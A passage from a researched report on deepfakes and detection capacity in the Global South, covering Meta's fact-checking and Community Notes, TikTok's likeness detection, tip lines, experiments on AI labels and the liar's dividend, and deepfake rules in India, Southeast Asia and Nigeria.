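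The EU data also don't show how much of this work concerns deepfakes. Platforms must file a record of each moderation decision, in which they can select synthetic media as a content type. TikTok never selected it in the second half of 2025, while X selected it for almost all of its roughly 218,000 records. X also recorded that people had handled practically every case on the day of posting, which the auditors consider implausible.

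### Meta's fact-checking programme

Facebook's objection to the leaked figures was partly fair, because its fact-checking programme reached many countries where the company had few staff. Meta started the programme in 2016. The Reuters Institute's *Amid war, vicious attacks and political turmoil, global fact-checkers fear the impact* describes how it works. Meta's software picks out posts that are likely to be false, and independent organisations choose which to investigate and publish what they find. These organisations need certification from one of two professional networks, which check that they are non-partisan. They then rate the post, using ratings such as "False", "Missing context" and "Altered", which fits many deepfakes. Meta itself decides what to do about the post, and normally adds a label that links to the fact-check and shows the post to fewer people.

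Once a fact-checker has rated a clip, Meta's software looks for copies and treats them the same way, without a new investigation. In the first half of 2025, Facebook reduced the reach of fact-checked misinformation in the EU 8.98 million times, 7.03 million of them automatically, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). This should be especially useful in languages with few fact-checkers, since one Hausa-speaking journalist's verdict can apply to every copy the software recognises.

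The matching software misses some posts, however. In late 2025 the Oversight Board ruled on footage of a protest in Serbia that had been altered to look like a march in the Netherlands in support of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. Filipino fact-checkers had rated similar posts, but they did not review this one because their queue was too full. The Board recommended a separate queue for posts that resemble debunked ones but do not match them.

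Meta generally exempts politicians' own claims from its fact-checking programme, although it can act when a politician shares somebody else's debunked clip. This is a serious gap in India, where parties themselves published several of the most disputed videos.

Meta pays the organisations, but their contracts forbid them to disclose how much. The company said in 2022 that it had contributed more than $100 million to fact-checking since 2016, or about $17 million a year worldwide. In January 2025, when the programme covered more than 115 countries, Mark Zuckerberg announced that it would end in the United States. He said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. The programme has continued in other countries, and its members there include several organisations described in earlier sections, such as Dubawa, VERA Files and AFP.

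### Community Notes

In the United States, Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, which X already used. Users write a note explaining what is wrong with a post, and other users rate it. The note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The table compares notes with the older labels, based on *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). Mündges represents European fact-checkers, who would lose money if notes replaced them.

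| | Fact-checker's label | Community Note on Meta's platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it appears | A certified organisation | Users with differing views |
| Copies of the post | Software labels those it recognises | Each copy needs its own note |
| Effect on the post's reach | Usually a reduction | None |
| Cost to Meta | Payments to organisations | Volunteers write and rate |

Meta argues that requiring agreement protects notes from bias and that notes reach many people. By September 2026, the program had more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, and Meta counted over 200 million Americans who saw a note in July. Meta also told Indicator, a publication about online deception, that it adds notes to twice as many posts a day as fact-checkers' labels used to reach in the United States, and that the system is new and needs time.

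The claim about volume is hard to assess. Fifty thousand notes in a year and a half is about 90 a day. In the EU, Meta attached fact-checkers' labels to 49.3 million pieces of content in 2025, or about 135,000 a day. If the American programme treated copies in the same way, it is very unlikely to have labelled only 45 posts a day, so Meta may be comparing notes with original fact-checks and leaving copies out. Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with the 49.3 million labels, which is misleading in the other direction. If, hypothetically, the average European fact-check led to labels on 1,000 copies, 49.3 million labels would require about 49,000 fact-checks, and the two systems would have produced a similar number of original corrections. The big difference is in how the systems treat copies, which matters a great deal for deepfakes because people often download and repost them.

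Notes also seem to appear on different posts from fact-checks. Indicator looked at Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*). Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% on X. AFP chose which claims to check, so these figures cannot show what share of all falsehoods get a note, and volunteers may be correcting many that AFP does not cover. But they are strong evidence that notes do not replace AFP's fact-checking. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about fraud in New York's mayoral election.

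Notes are also slow to appear. In its submission to the Oversight Board, the Latin American fact-checking network LatamChequea (2025) put the average wait for a note on X at 14 days. A few notes on very old posts could raise that average, so the typical wait may be much shorter. Still, the fake recording of Mahamudu Bawumia appeared four days before Ghana voted, and a note that needs support from both sides would presumably take longest in the last week of a bitter campaign.

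All of this evidence comes from X or the United States, both of which have many English-speaking volunteers. A small language community has fewer people to write and rate notes. AI might help with the writing. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to figures from Indicator that Mündges cites. But the raters would still have to understand the language and the politics.

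Users outside the United States do not see notes by American contributors, and Meta discourages fact-checkers from labelling posts by publishers in other countries. A false post by an American publisher can therefore have a note in the United States but no note or label when users see it in Lagos or Manila.

### The test in Latin America

On 9 September 2026, Meta announced that it had begun testing notes in 16 countries, covering nearly all of Spanish-speaking Latin America. The test does not include Brazil. People can sign up to write and rate notes, but the public cannot see the results yet, and fact-checking continues in the meantime, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*. Meta hopes notes will eventually make the fact-checking programme unnecessary. It gave no date and promised to judge each country separately. It did not say what results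 would persuade it to keep professional fact-checkers, how quickly a note would have to appear, or how many viral falsehoods notes would have to cover.

The Oversight Board objected the next day. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), the Board urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking and pointed out that notes often rely on fact-checks. If professional fact-checking shrinks, volunteers will have less to cite. Meta had asked the Board for advice on taking notes worldwide, and the Board accepted the request in the second half of 2025, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The Board warned of harm to human rights in polarised countries and during tense elections. Meta funds the Board but does not have to follow this kind of advice.

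*Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026) reports that LatamChequea, which has 47 member organisations, made the same request as the Board. The Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales warned in a later column, *Las notas comunitarias de Meta y los riesgos para los derechos humanos*, that political movements already use social media as a weapon and could exploit the new system. Meta does not appear to have announced public notes or an end to fact-checking in any of the 16 countries by early December. Europe may also be affected, since Meta says it is still reviewing its practices there in light of Community Notes.

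### What fact-checkers live on

allAfrica's *What Gets Fact-Checked?* (2026) cites a count of about 450 fact-checking organisations in more than 100 countries in June 2025. Meta's funding matters to many of them, but to different degrees. When the Reuters Institute interviewed seven organisations soon after Zuckerberg's announcement, those willing to give a figure put Meta's share at 20% to 30% of their budget. None expected to close without it. In Brazil, Aos Fatos also sells technology and journalism and has paying members, and Agência Lupa runs workshops. Kemi Busari, the editor of Dubawa, said an abrupt end like the American one would have forced it to cut staff, but a year's notice would probably be enough to find other income.

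The Mongolian Fact-Checking Center was more exposed, because Meta was its main source of income. Its founder, Dulamkhorloo Baatar, also leads a journalism centre that depended heavily on the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Funding from both Meta and USAID shrank. *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) describes how the fact-checkers kept going by working with companies and government bodies, including the police on scams. This arrangement may be harmless for scams but is more awkward when a suspicious clip shows a minister, although Baatar says the centre has protected its independence.

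Francisco also reports a survey of 137 organisations by the International Fact-Checking Network, one of the two bodies that certify Meta's partners. Teams of ten or fewer people made up 61.7% of them in 2025, about 12 percentage points less than a year earlier. Some small teams may have closed, but others may have grown or not answered, so the survey is weak evidence of how many closed because of the cuts. The network's director says the sudden end of USAID's support had a big effect. Nobody seems to have calculated the total that fact-checkers in Asia, Africa or Latin America lost, and the confidentiality clauses in Meta's contracts make that difficult.

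Fear, as well as a lack of money, can limit fact-checking. The allAfrica article describes interviews with 19 fact-checkers in four African countries. Those in Cameroon mostly avoided politics because they were afraid, and checked rumours about accidents and footballers instead. A grant would not make it safer for them to examine a deepfake that helps the government.

Dependence on Meta also shapes what fact-checkers look at. Dubawa studied the published work of three African organisations from Nigeria's 2023 election and found more falsehoods on Facebook than on any other platform. Facebook may have carried the most, but Dubawa had been Meta's partner since 2019, and an organisation that Meta pays to check Facebook posts will find many falsehoods there.

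### AI labels and likeness detection

Platforms' labels for AI-made media could reduce the work of moderators and fact-checkers if they appeared consistently and in a language the viewer reads. Meta's labels met neither condition in the Iraqi Kurdistan case, and the Oversight Board recommended that Meta display them in the language each user has chosen for the app. This is one of the easiest proposed improvements to make, because it requires translation but no new detection technology.

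In June 2025, Meta's Oversight Board overturned the company's decision to leave up an advertisement in which an imitation of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoted an online game. The Board found that Meta's ordinary reviewers had no authority to enforce the rule against such impersonations because the company reserved that power for specialist teams. Obvious fakes can therefore stay online even in a country with plenty of moderators who speak its language.

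TikTok has instead given this work to the people deepfakes imitate. On 20 November 2026 it launched a "likeness detection" tool for politicians and accounts with many followers. Users first prove their identity through an outside company, and TikTok then notifies them of AI-generated videos that seem to show them, which they can report (Kitson, 2026, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*).

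TikTok is gradually launching a tool worldwide to help public figures detect deepfakes. It presented the tool as preparation for a wave of European elections in 2027, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *TikTok Launches Tool to Help Public Figures Detect Deepfakes Globally* (2026). Nigeria also votes early in 2027, and how much the tool helps there will depend on when Nigerian candidates get access and whether the identity check accepts their documents.

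TikTok's tool would have missed several of the fakes in earlier sections anyway. Suharto and Nelson Mandela are dead and cannot enrol, and the Nigerian newsreader who accused the army of protecting cattle was invented, so there was no real person to enrol. TikTok describes the tool in terms of a person's image, so it may not help against a cloned voice like the one in the Tinubu notes, which spread in a TikTok video showing somebody else. The tool also favours politicians with staff to read the notifications, and some of those politicians will be tempted to report embarrassing footage that is real. TikTok will then need a reliable detector, or a moderator who understands the clip, to reject those reports.

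### WhatsApp and tip lines

None of these measures works in private WhatsApp chats, because encryption prevents the company from comparing a clip with those that fact-checkers have debunked, labeling it or showing it to fewer people. WhatsApp can still slow a clip's spread without knowing its content. The app tracks repeated forwarding, marks messages that have been forwarded many times, and lets people forward these to only one chat at a time. If a recipient reports a message, their phone sends WhatsApp a readable copy. WhatsApp Channels, by contrast, are public feeds without this encryption, and they first appeared in the EU's list of transparency reports in August 2026.

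Tip lines, like user reports, work without weakening encryption. Someone who doubts a clip forwards it to a fact-checker's number, and the phone sends a new copy that the fact-checker can open. Software groups incoming clips that look or sound alike. If the organisation has already checked a clip, the sender can get an automatic reply with the verdict within seconds. If not, the number of people asking about it helps staff decide what to check next. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit receives clips from the public this way.

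Tip lines can reveal a good deal about private sharing. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *Tiplines to Uncover Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms*, compared messages sent to a tip line during India's 2019 election with content from large public WhatsApp groups. The tip line covered the most popular material well and received most of it before it appeared in the groups. It would more easily miss rarer items or those confined to small family chats.

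A tip line replies only to the person who asked, who then has to decide whether to contradict a relative in front of the family. Like Dubawa's chatbot, it also helps only people who already have doubts.

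## Would better detection reduce the harm?

The last part of the claimed mismatch is that weak detection capacity makes deepfake harm worse. A correct verdict isn't enough to prevent harm. Correct verdicts did not stop crowds from looting Sri Mulyani's house or lead Meta to label every copy of the Kurdish vote-rigging audio.

### Five steps between a fake and prevented harm

Detection prevents harm from a misleading item only if the item was made with AI, it reaches someone who can check it, the verdict is right and comes in time, and people or platforms act on the verdict. The first condition excludes cheapfakes, which are misleading items made without AI.

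As an invented example, suppose AI-made items cause 20% of the harm from misleading media, and 30% of that harm comes from items that reach a checker. Checkers are right about 70% of those, 30% of the correct verdicts come in time, and people or platforms act on half of the timely ones. The share of harm prevented is then

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0063,

or about 0.6%. The table shows what improvements would add.

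| Change | Harm prevented | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.63% | – |
| Accuracy rises from 0.7 to 0.95 | 0.86% | 36% |
| Timeliness rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | 1.26% | 100% |
| Both | 1.71% | 171% |

Doubling any of the five values would double the share of harm prevented, but accuracy is already too high to double. Even a perfect detector would prevent only 0.9% of the harm if nothing else changed.

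The same arithmetic can compare countries. Suppose a better-equipped country has the same accuracy, but its values for reaching a checker, timeliness and action are each 50% higher. It would prevent 2.1% of the harm, more than three times the 0.6% prevented in the first country. With these values, a large inequality in detection makes only a small difference to total harm.

The real values are mostly unknown. Data from the Indian fact-checkers BOOM provide a partial check on the first. Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality* reports that 219 of BOOM's 1,067 fact-checks in 2025, or 20.5%, involved AI-generated content. That is close to the 0.2 in the example, but it is a share of fact-checks, not of harm. For the second, a World Economic Forum article (2024) reports that the WhatsApp tip line of India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit received hundreds of different audio and video files in its first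 months. This number cannot be turned into a share because nobody knows how many suspicious clips were circulating.

The steps also affect one another. Clips that are hard to judge tend to take longest, as the Thiagarajan recordings did, so multiplying separately measured averages could overstate what detection achieves. The formula also assumes that acting on a verdict removes all the harm, and it leaves out the damage done by wrong verdicts. But it could understate the benefit by leaving out any fakes that people decide not to make because they expect to be caught.

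### The sceptical case

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that generative AI had much less influence on the 2024 elections than many people predicted. A fake can't have any effect unless people see it, and voters already have more political material than they can take in. People who see it rarely change their vote, because party loyalty, identity and personal experience matter more. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on American voters' choices in general elections.

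They also argue that better technology does little to make false stories more successful. People accept and share falsehoods that fit their views, and an old photograph with a false caption is usually good enough. Who shares a video matters more than how realistic it is.

Some of their evidence comes from the Global South. Researchers who examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. By one estimate, deepfakes made up 1.9% of the material that professional fact-checkers examined in Bangladesh. A study of South Africa's 2024 election found only a handful of AI-made items, most of them crude. If AI accounted for 1% of the harm in the example above instead of 20%, detection would prevent about 0.03% of the total.

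This is a strong case against the idea that deepfakes decided elections in 2024, but it applies less well to some of the places discussed here. Simon and Altay limit their argument to broadly democratic systems, which excludes Burkina Faso and Myanmar under military rule. They accept that AI content could have more effect where little other information circulates. Their conclusion also depends partly on trusted news organisations behaving responsibly, and the field experiments on persuasion were done in the United States. They say the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones.

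Another reason for doubt is that many political deepfakes are not meant to fool anyone. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) classified 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election, sampled from Purdue University's database of political deepfakes. Only 11.6% were both realistic and negative, and 10.1% were realistic and flattering. The other 78.3% were obviously unreal, for example showing a candidate as a superhero or a film villain. Wack and colleagues conclude that most political deepfakes in the database do not aim to mislead.

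For these, viewers learn little from a verdict of "AI-made." But the sample is small and American, and its items are not weighted by how many people saw them. The lack of weighting matters because *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most synthetic images reached small audiences, while the rare, highly realistic fabrications drew more engagement than most other political categories. A small fraction of deepfakes could therefore cause most of the harm.

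The five steps also help assess Sabhanaz Rashid Diya's objection that money for detection should go to trusted news outlets and civil society groups instead. A trusted local newsroom can check cheapfakes as well as deepfakes, so the first value, 0.2, no longer applies. With the other four values unchanged, the newsroom would prevent 3.15% of the harm from all misleading media, five times as much as work on AI-generated media alone. Her objection is weaker if the money would not otherwise have gone to journalism. A technology company's research budget probably would not, but a foundation's grant might. Diya told WIRED that she thought more money was going to detection, but the article gives no amounts.

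### Are elections the right test?

WITNESS argues that the danger has not passed, even though AI did not swing an election. anlen points to wars and protests, where false material can do damage within hours. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, a viral deepfake showed a Pakistani general apparently conceding defeat. anlen argues that such clips can do harm without being convincing, because they can spread and overwhelm moderators before anyone checks them.

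The argument rightly widens the definition of harm, but it does not show that better detectors are the remedy. If a clip does harm because it spreads quickly and is repeated, even when it looks false, more accurate detection will add little. Faster detection and better moderation would help more.

An analysis published by the Munich Security Conference (2024) falls between the two. It found that AI had a negligible effect on that year's elections up to September but warned against complacency. It said the tools were likely to become more persuasive and warned that the amount of synthetic material could lead people to stop following the news. It noted that people use sexual deepfakes to drive women out of politics, a harm that election results may not show.

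Later evidence weakens the sceptics' claim that AI-made fakes are rare. AI's share of BOOM's fact-checks more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and BOOM reported extensive use of deepfakes, manipulated videos and fabricated endorsements in the state elections in Delhi and Bihar. But BOOM chooses what to check, and some of the increase is "AI slop", low-quality material made to attract attention. The figures also don't measure any effect on votes. In January 2025, the Indian fact-checking site Alt News examined a video of a supposed palace that the Aam Aadmi Party had posted. The video still had the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, so nobody needed a detector to tell that it was AI-made.

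Evidence from Sudan supports part of each side's case. Mohamed's *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) finds that AI-made disinformation is still limited in Sudanese feeds, as the sceptics would expect. But people there also reject authentic footage as AI-made, a harm that a count of deepfakes would miss.

### Do labels and corrections change beliefs?

The best evidence from outside the richest countries concerns ordinary fact-checks. Researchers tested 22 of them in simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. The fact-checks reduced belief in false claims, and most of the effects were still apparent more than two weeks later. People in Nigeria and South Africa can therefore benefit from a correction if they see it. The experiments did not test whether a correction would reach them, and corrections often don't reach people when a clip spreads through private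 groups.

Correcting a false belief may not change much else. Simon and Altay cite research in which fact-checks reliably corrected false beliefs but barely changed how people felt about candidates or how they intended to vote.

Most experiments on AI labels come from rich countries. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed posts with misleading AI-made images, with or without a label, to 7,579 Americans. Labels of all kinds reduced belief in the posts' claims by an average of between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect that would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to roughly the 41st. A label saying only that AI had generated the image had no clear effect on people's willingness to share it, but the labels "Manipulated" and "False" reduced that willingness in the first of the two experiments.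 Platforms that tell people only how an image was made may therefore do less to slow its spread than platforms that warn that it is misleading.

Labels can also affect posts that do not have them. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) notes that an experiment using only misleading AI-made images cannot reveal such side effects. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which also tested ordinary photographs and true claims, found that labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-made images. But they also made participants more sceptical of true claims with labelled images and more inclined to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. This last effect is worrying where cheapfakes outnumber deepfakes, because a viewer may take the absence of an AI label as a sign that an old, miscaptioned photograph is genuine.

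In an experiment with more than 400 people, reported by The Debrief, an AI label on science posts could similarly make false posts more credible and accurate ones less so. Labels may also have no effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read arguments about public policies, which were about equally persuasive whether or not readers were told that AI had written them. The study tested arguments, not fabricated events, so the result may not apply to deepfakes.

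Some viewers still rely on a video they know is fake. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a deepfake in which an invented local official admits taking a bribe. In their second experiment, 86.5% of viewers who got no warning judged him guilty because of the video. The share fell to 47.1% among viewers warned beforehand that this video was a deepfake, and was 10.4% among those who watched a version in which noise drowned out the confession. The warning therefore removed about half of the video's effect.

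In their first experiment, more than half of the people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to judge the official guilty. The fictional setting may explain some of this, because viewers may have taken the video as a clue within the story. But the conditions were more favorable to labels than they usually are, because viewers saw the warning before the video, whereas a fact-check normally comes afterwards.

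Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether corrections repair a politician's reputation. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. The deepfakes showed two politicians making extreme statements, which most viewers found hard to believe, but opinions of the politicians fell anyway. Fact-checks further reduced belief in the videos but did not undo this damage. However, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which journalistic fact-checks could reduce the damage from fake videos suggesting a scandal. Perhaps viewers learn more from a correction when the accusation is plausible.

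In the American and Dutch research, most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, even though fact-checks had not repaired it. If the same happens outside experiments, a fake released a month before an election may do little lasting harm, while one released the day before could still affect the vote. But participants saw the deepfake only once or twice, and a real campaign can keep repeating it.

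In Sudan, a correct verdict also failed to stop a fake from spreading. In March 2024, someone created a recording in which Hemedti, the leader of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, seemed to conspire with civilian politicians. The public learned that it was AI-made, but people later shared it as authentic, and Mohamed reports that national television helped to spread it. The Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports also struggle to correct what people remember seeing and to reach as many people as the fakes do.

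### How well does the liar's dividend work?

Researchers disagree about the size of the liar's dividend. A team writing for Brookings, a US think tank, surveyed more than 15,000 Americans between 2020 and 2022, using real political scandals. False denials helped politicians when people read about a scandal but were largely ineffective when people saw a video of it.

A newer German experiment found an effect with video too. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people an authentic clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or falsely called the video a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, they rated the politician just over 4 after the deepfake claim and about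 3 after the apology.

This does not necessarily contradict the American result. The German study compared denial with an apology, which confirms the accusation, while the American video experiments compared denial with silence. An apology may have hurt the politicians more than the lie helped them. Only about a sixth of the advantage of denying over apologising was linked to viewers' greater suspicion that the video was fake. If that estimate is right, proof of authenticity would remove only part of that advantage.

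In Sudan, one claim of AI fakery failed and another succeeded. The one that failed came in July 2023, when the politician Mubarak Ardol said that an authentic leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's post and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of his statement and 1.9% expressed trust. Many commenters thought AI could not yet produce the recording's inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. That argument will become less reliable as generators improve.

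By contrast, a rumour that Hemedti had died early in the war was very persistent. Supporters of the army dismissed videos of him as AI-made, although deepfake detection contradicted them. Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumour. Of the 378 who had seen a video of him since his supposed death, 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure. Many people wanted him dead, as punishment or because they hoped it would end the war, and the correct detection result did not convince them.

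Social media commenters judged an actual deepfake in much the same way. In March 2024, a news presenter posted a fake recording in which Sudan's army chief seemed to order attacks on civilians. Distrust was the main reaction in 82.1% of the comments. When Mohamed sorted the reasons commenters gave, the most common was suspicion of the person who posted the recording, and the use of AI made up only 10.3%. People were mostly right to reject the recording, but their reasons could also lead them to reject an authentic one. Comments are imperfect evidence, because they show what active users chose to write and which comments others liked.

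### When detection itself does harm

A false alarm can discredit good evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky also attached their warning to a real video of the official's confession, the share of viewers who judged him guilty because of the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A general reminder that deepfakes exist made people less certain of his guilt, even though they were no more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings.

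False alarms are especially dangerous when an authentic video shows an abuse and the detector makes more mistakes on faces like those of the victims or witnesses. A government can exploit these errors without controlling a detector. Free tools often give conflicting results, so an official can publish the one false alarm and ignore the rest.

Officials can misuse correct verdicts too. When Nigeria's presidency demanded the prosecution of an activist over the Tinubu voice notes, it was right that the notes were fake but wrong about who was responsible. A perfect detector would have confirmed that the notes were fake, which might have made the false accusation against the activist seem more credible.

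Broad laws increase the risk that detection will be used against critics. Sudan's cybercrime law makes it an offence to spread falsehoods online with intent to "diminish the prestige of the state", and Mohamed gives the penalty as four years in prison, flogging or both. Under such a law, prosecutors could use a finding that a critic's video is AI-made as evidence, even if the video is satire. Diya also fears that detectors which wrongly flag material from outside the United States and Europe will inflate the number of apparent deepfakes and give legislators a reason to crack down on an imaginary problem. Both dangers are plausible, but there is little evidence yet of how often either occurs.

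### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

The harm from sexual deepfakes does not depend on viewers believing the images. A girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude picture of her is humiliated even if they all know it is fake. Detection matters more when her family or school thinks the picture is real and might punish her. Otherwise, she mainly needs someone to remove the images, stop new copies and find the person who made them. A platform that bans all sexual images shared without consent can act without first establishing whether AI was involved. UNICEF's survey suggests that the biggest obstacle is often that nobody reports the abuse.

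Fraud depends on belief, but often only one person has to believe the fake, and only until the money is gone. Detecting a cloned voice the day after a phone call is too late. An automatic warning during the call could help, though cloned voices are harder to detect in compressed telephone audio. If the caller claims to be a relative, the victim can also hang up and call the relative on a known number, which requires no detector. A bank can delay an unusual transfer whether the voice was cloned or belonged to a human impersonator.

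Better detection could probably do more good against public scam videos than in elections. The fake videos of Indonesia's president offering cash, for example, repeatedly used the same trick. A platform that recognised these videos could remove them before most people saw them, without having to change anyone's political beliefs.

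## What do existing laws and international agreements do about the mismatch?

Most rules on deepfakes ban them, require labels or order their removal. Few add detection capacity in the countries where the harm occurs. CIVICUS concluded in 2025 that existing frameworks focused on takedowns and labels, that many countries in the Global South had no specific law on synthetic media, and that those with one often risked criminalising free expression. Several governments have since tightened their rules, and India now requires large platforms to look for fakes themselves.

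### India's 2026 rules

India's IT ministry amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026, effective 20 February. The new duties apply to audio and visual material created or altered by computer so that it seems authentic (SCC Online, 2026). They exempt good-faith editing that does not distort the meaning. This wording seems to cover some cheapfakes, such as the cut speech by Amit Shah, but not an old clip with a false caption.

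A platform that offers AI tools must try to stop people from using them to make nonconsensual sexual images, false documents or deceptive depictions of real people and events. It must label the AI-made material it allows and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Platforms with more than five million users must also ask uploaders whether a file is synthetic and check the answer before publication.

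Platforms now have three hours to obey an order to remove unlawful material, down from 36, and two hours to deal with complaints about nudity or impersonation, down from 24. Faster removal helps the victim of a sexual deepfake, because each new viewer adds to the harm, but it is less useful for a disputed political recording. Even BOOM's quick check of the Maharashtra voice notes took until the next day, so a platform will often have to remove such a clip before anyone independent has examined it.

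WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) argues that setting the same removal deadline for child abuse material and defamation encourages platforms to remove content first and review it later. A politician could then get authentic footage taken down by calling it AI-made. WITNESS also objects that users have no way to contest a removal. IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) notes that the government runs an appeals forum for platforms' decisions, but an appeal is of little use if the uploader was never notified of the removal or if an election has already passed.

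The duty to check uploaders' answers creates demand for detectors that work on Indian material, but the platforms will own them and need not share them with fact-checkers. According to Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech* (2026), officials promised companies time to adapt before strict enforcement and expected them to demonstrate their tools' reliability to the government on request. A newsroom in Chennai would not learn from a private demonstration how often a tool is wrong on Tamil material. WITNESS considers detectors too unreliable to be a basis for any legal enforcement, and the error rates on compressed audio and dark-skinned faces support that view.

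A separate government programme, the IndiaAI Mission, does more for detection capacity. The Press Information Bureau (2025) announced five projects under the mission, chosen from more than 400 proposals. One is Saakshya, a deepfake detection system from the Indian Institutes of Technology in Jodhpur and Madras. Another, AI Vishleshak, aims to improve the detection of forged audio and video, and the institute in Kharagpur is working on a real-time detector for cloned voices. Prokerala's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026) puts the number of approved detection projects at 13. That is probably too high, since the five announced in 2025 include work on bias audits and resilience testing as well as detection. The Jodhpur institute has already helped produce one detector that BOOM used, so the funding may well produce usable tools, but it is unclear whether fact-checkers will have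 access to them.

Telangana Today's *Govt holds technical talks with Meta over deepfakes, harmful AI content* (2026) reports that unlabelled AI videos were still visible on Meta's platforms six months after the rules took effect, and that officials asked the company why. The talks began after Facebook temporarily restricted a post by Prime Minister Modi, for which Mark Zuckerberg apologised. Business Today's *Indian govt, Meta to hold another round of talks this week* (2026) reports that the government wanted more human oversight of moderation and better knowledge of Indian languages and culture. Both are part of detection capacity, and governments rarely ask for them so directly.

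Prokerala's *Govt asks Meta to align content policies with Indian laws* (2026) reports that officials also asked Meta to have a person review posts from prominent verified accounts before classifying them as deepfakes. Human review is sensible, but a special rule for prominent accounts would mostly benefit people who already have influence. It could also delay action against parties' official accounts. By 18 August, officials had seen "some action" from Meta on child sexual abuse material, according to ThePrint's *‘Message has gone home’* (2026). The officials did not announce any increase in moderators who know Indian languages.

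### What bargaining power does a smaller market have?

India could threaten Meta with the loss of its legal immunity for users' posts in one of the company's largest markets. The dispute over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows what countries with less leverage can obtain. In late December 2025, X users were using Grok to produce up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour, many based on photographs of real people. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) describes them as the first countries to block it. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

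All three countries obtained promises. Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot* reports that xAI told the Philippines it would adapt Grok to the local market and exclude pornography. Malaysia lifted its block after nearly two weeks, citing extra safeguards that it did not describe. Indonesia waited three weeks and obtained a written commitment from X, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). In that letter, X listed stronger technical protection, limits on some features and a procedure for responding to incidents. The Indonesian ministry said it would keep testing these measures and would block Grok again if they failed (VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*).

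It is hard to tell how much of this the blocks achieved, because X was also under pressure from Britain and other rich countries when it announced its main restrictions on 14 January. The German broadcaster DW reported that X stopped all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, but blocked the generation of new images of this type only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Countries with a relevant law therefore received more protection than those without one, regardless of size.

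Earlier disputes also suggest that a country can win concessions by blocking a service. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X for more than five weeks in 2024, until the company paid its fines and appointed a legal representative. Nigeria blocked Twitter, as X was then called, for seven months from June 2021 and said afterwards that the company had agreed to register there. But users lose the service, and a West African regional court later ruled that the Nigerian ban had violated freedom of expression. *Grok* (Trajano, 2026) adds that unilateral bans can push users towards less regulated tools, and recommends common standards across Southeast Asia.

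The Grok blocks did not add detection capacity, but victims of sexual deepfakes usually need prevention and removal more than a verdict.

### Nigerian, South African and Chinese law

Nigeria relies mainly on its general cybercrime law. As amended in 2024, it bans knowingly sending false messages in order to cause a breakdown of law and order or threaten life, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. That could cover a fake like the news broadcast about the army in Benue, but police have also used the law against journalists. Under a 2022 code of practice, platforms that receive a complaint about sexual images shared without consent should remove them within 24 hours.

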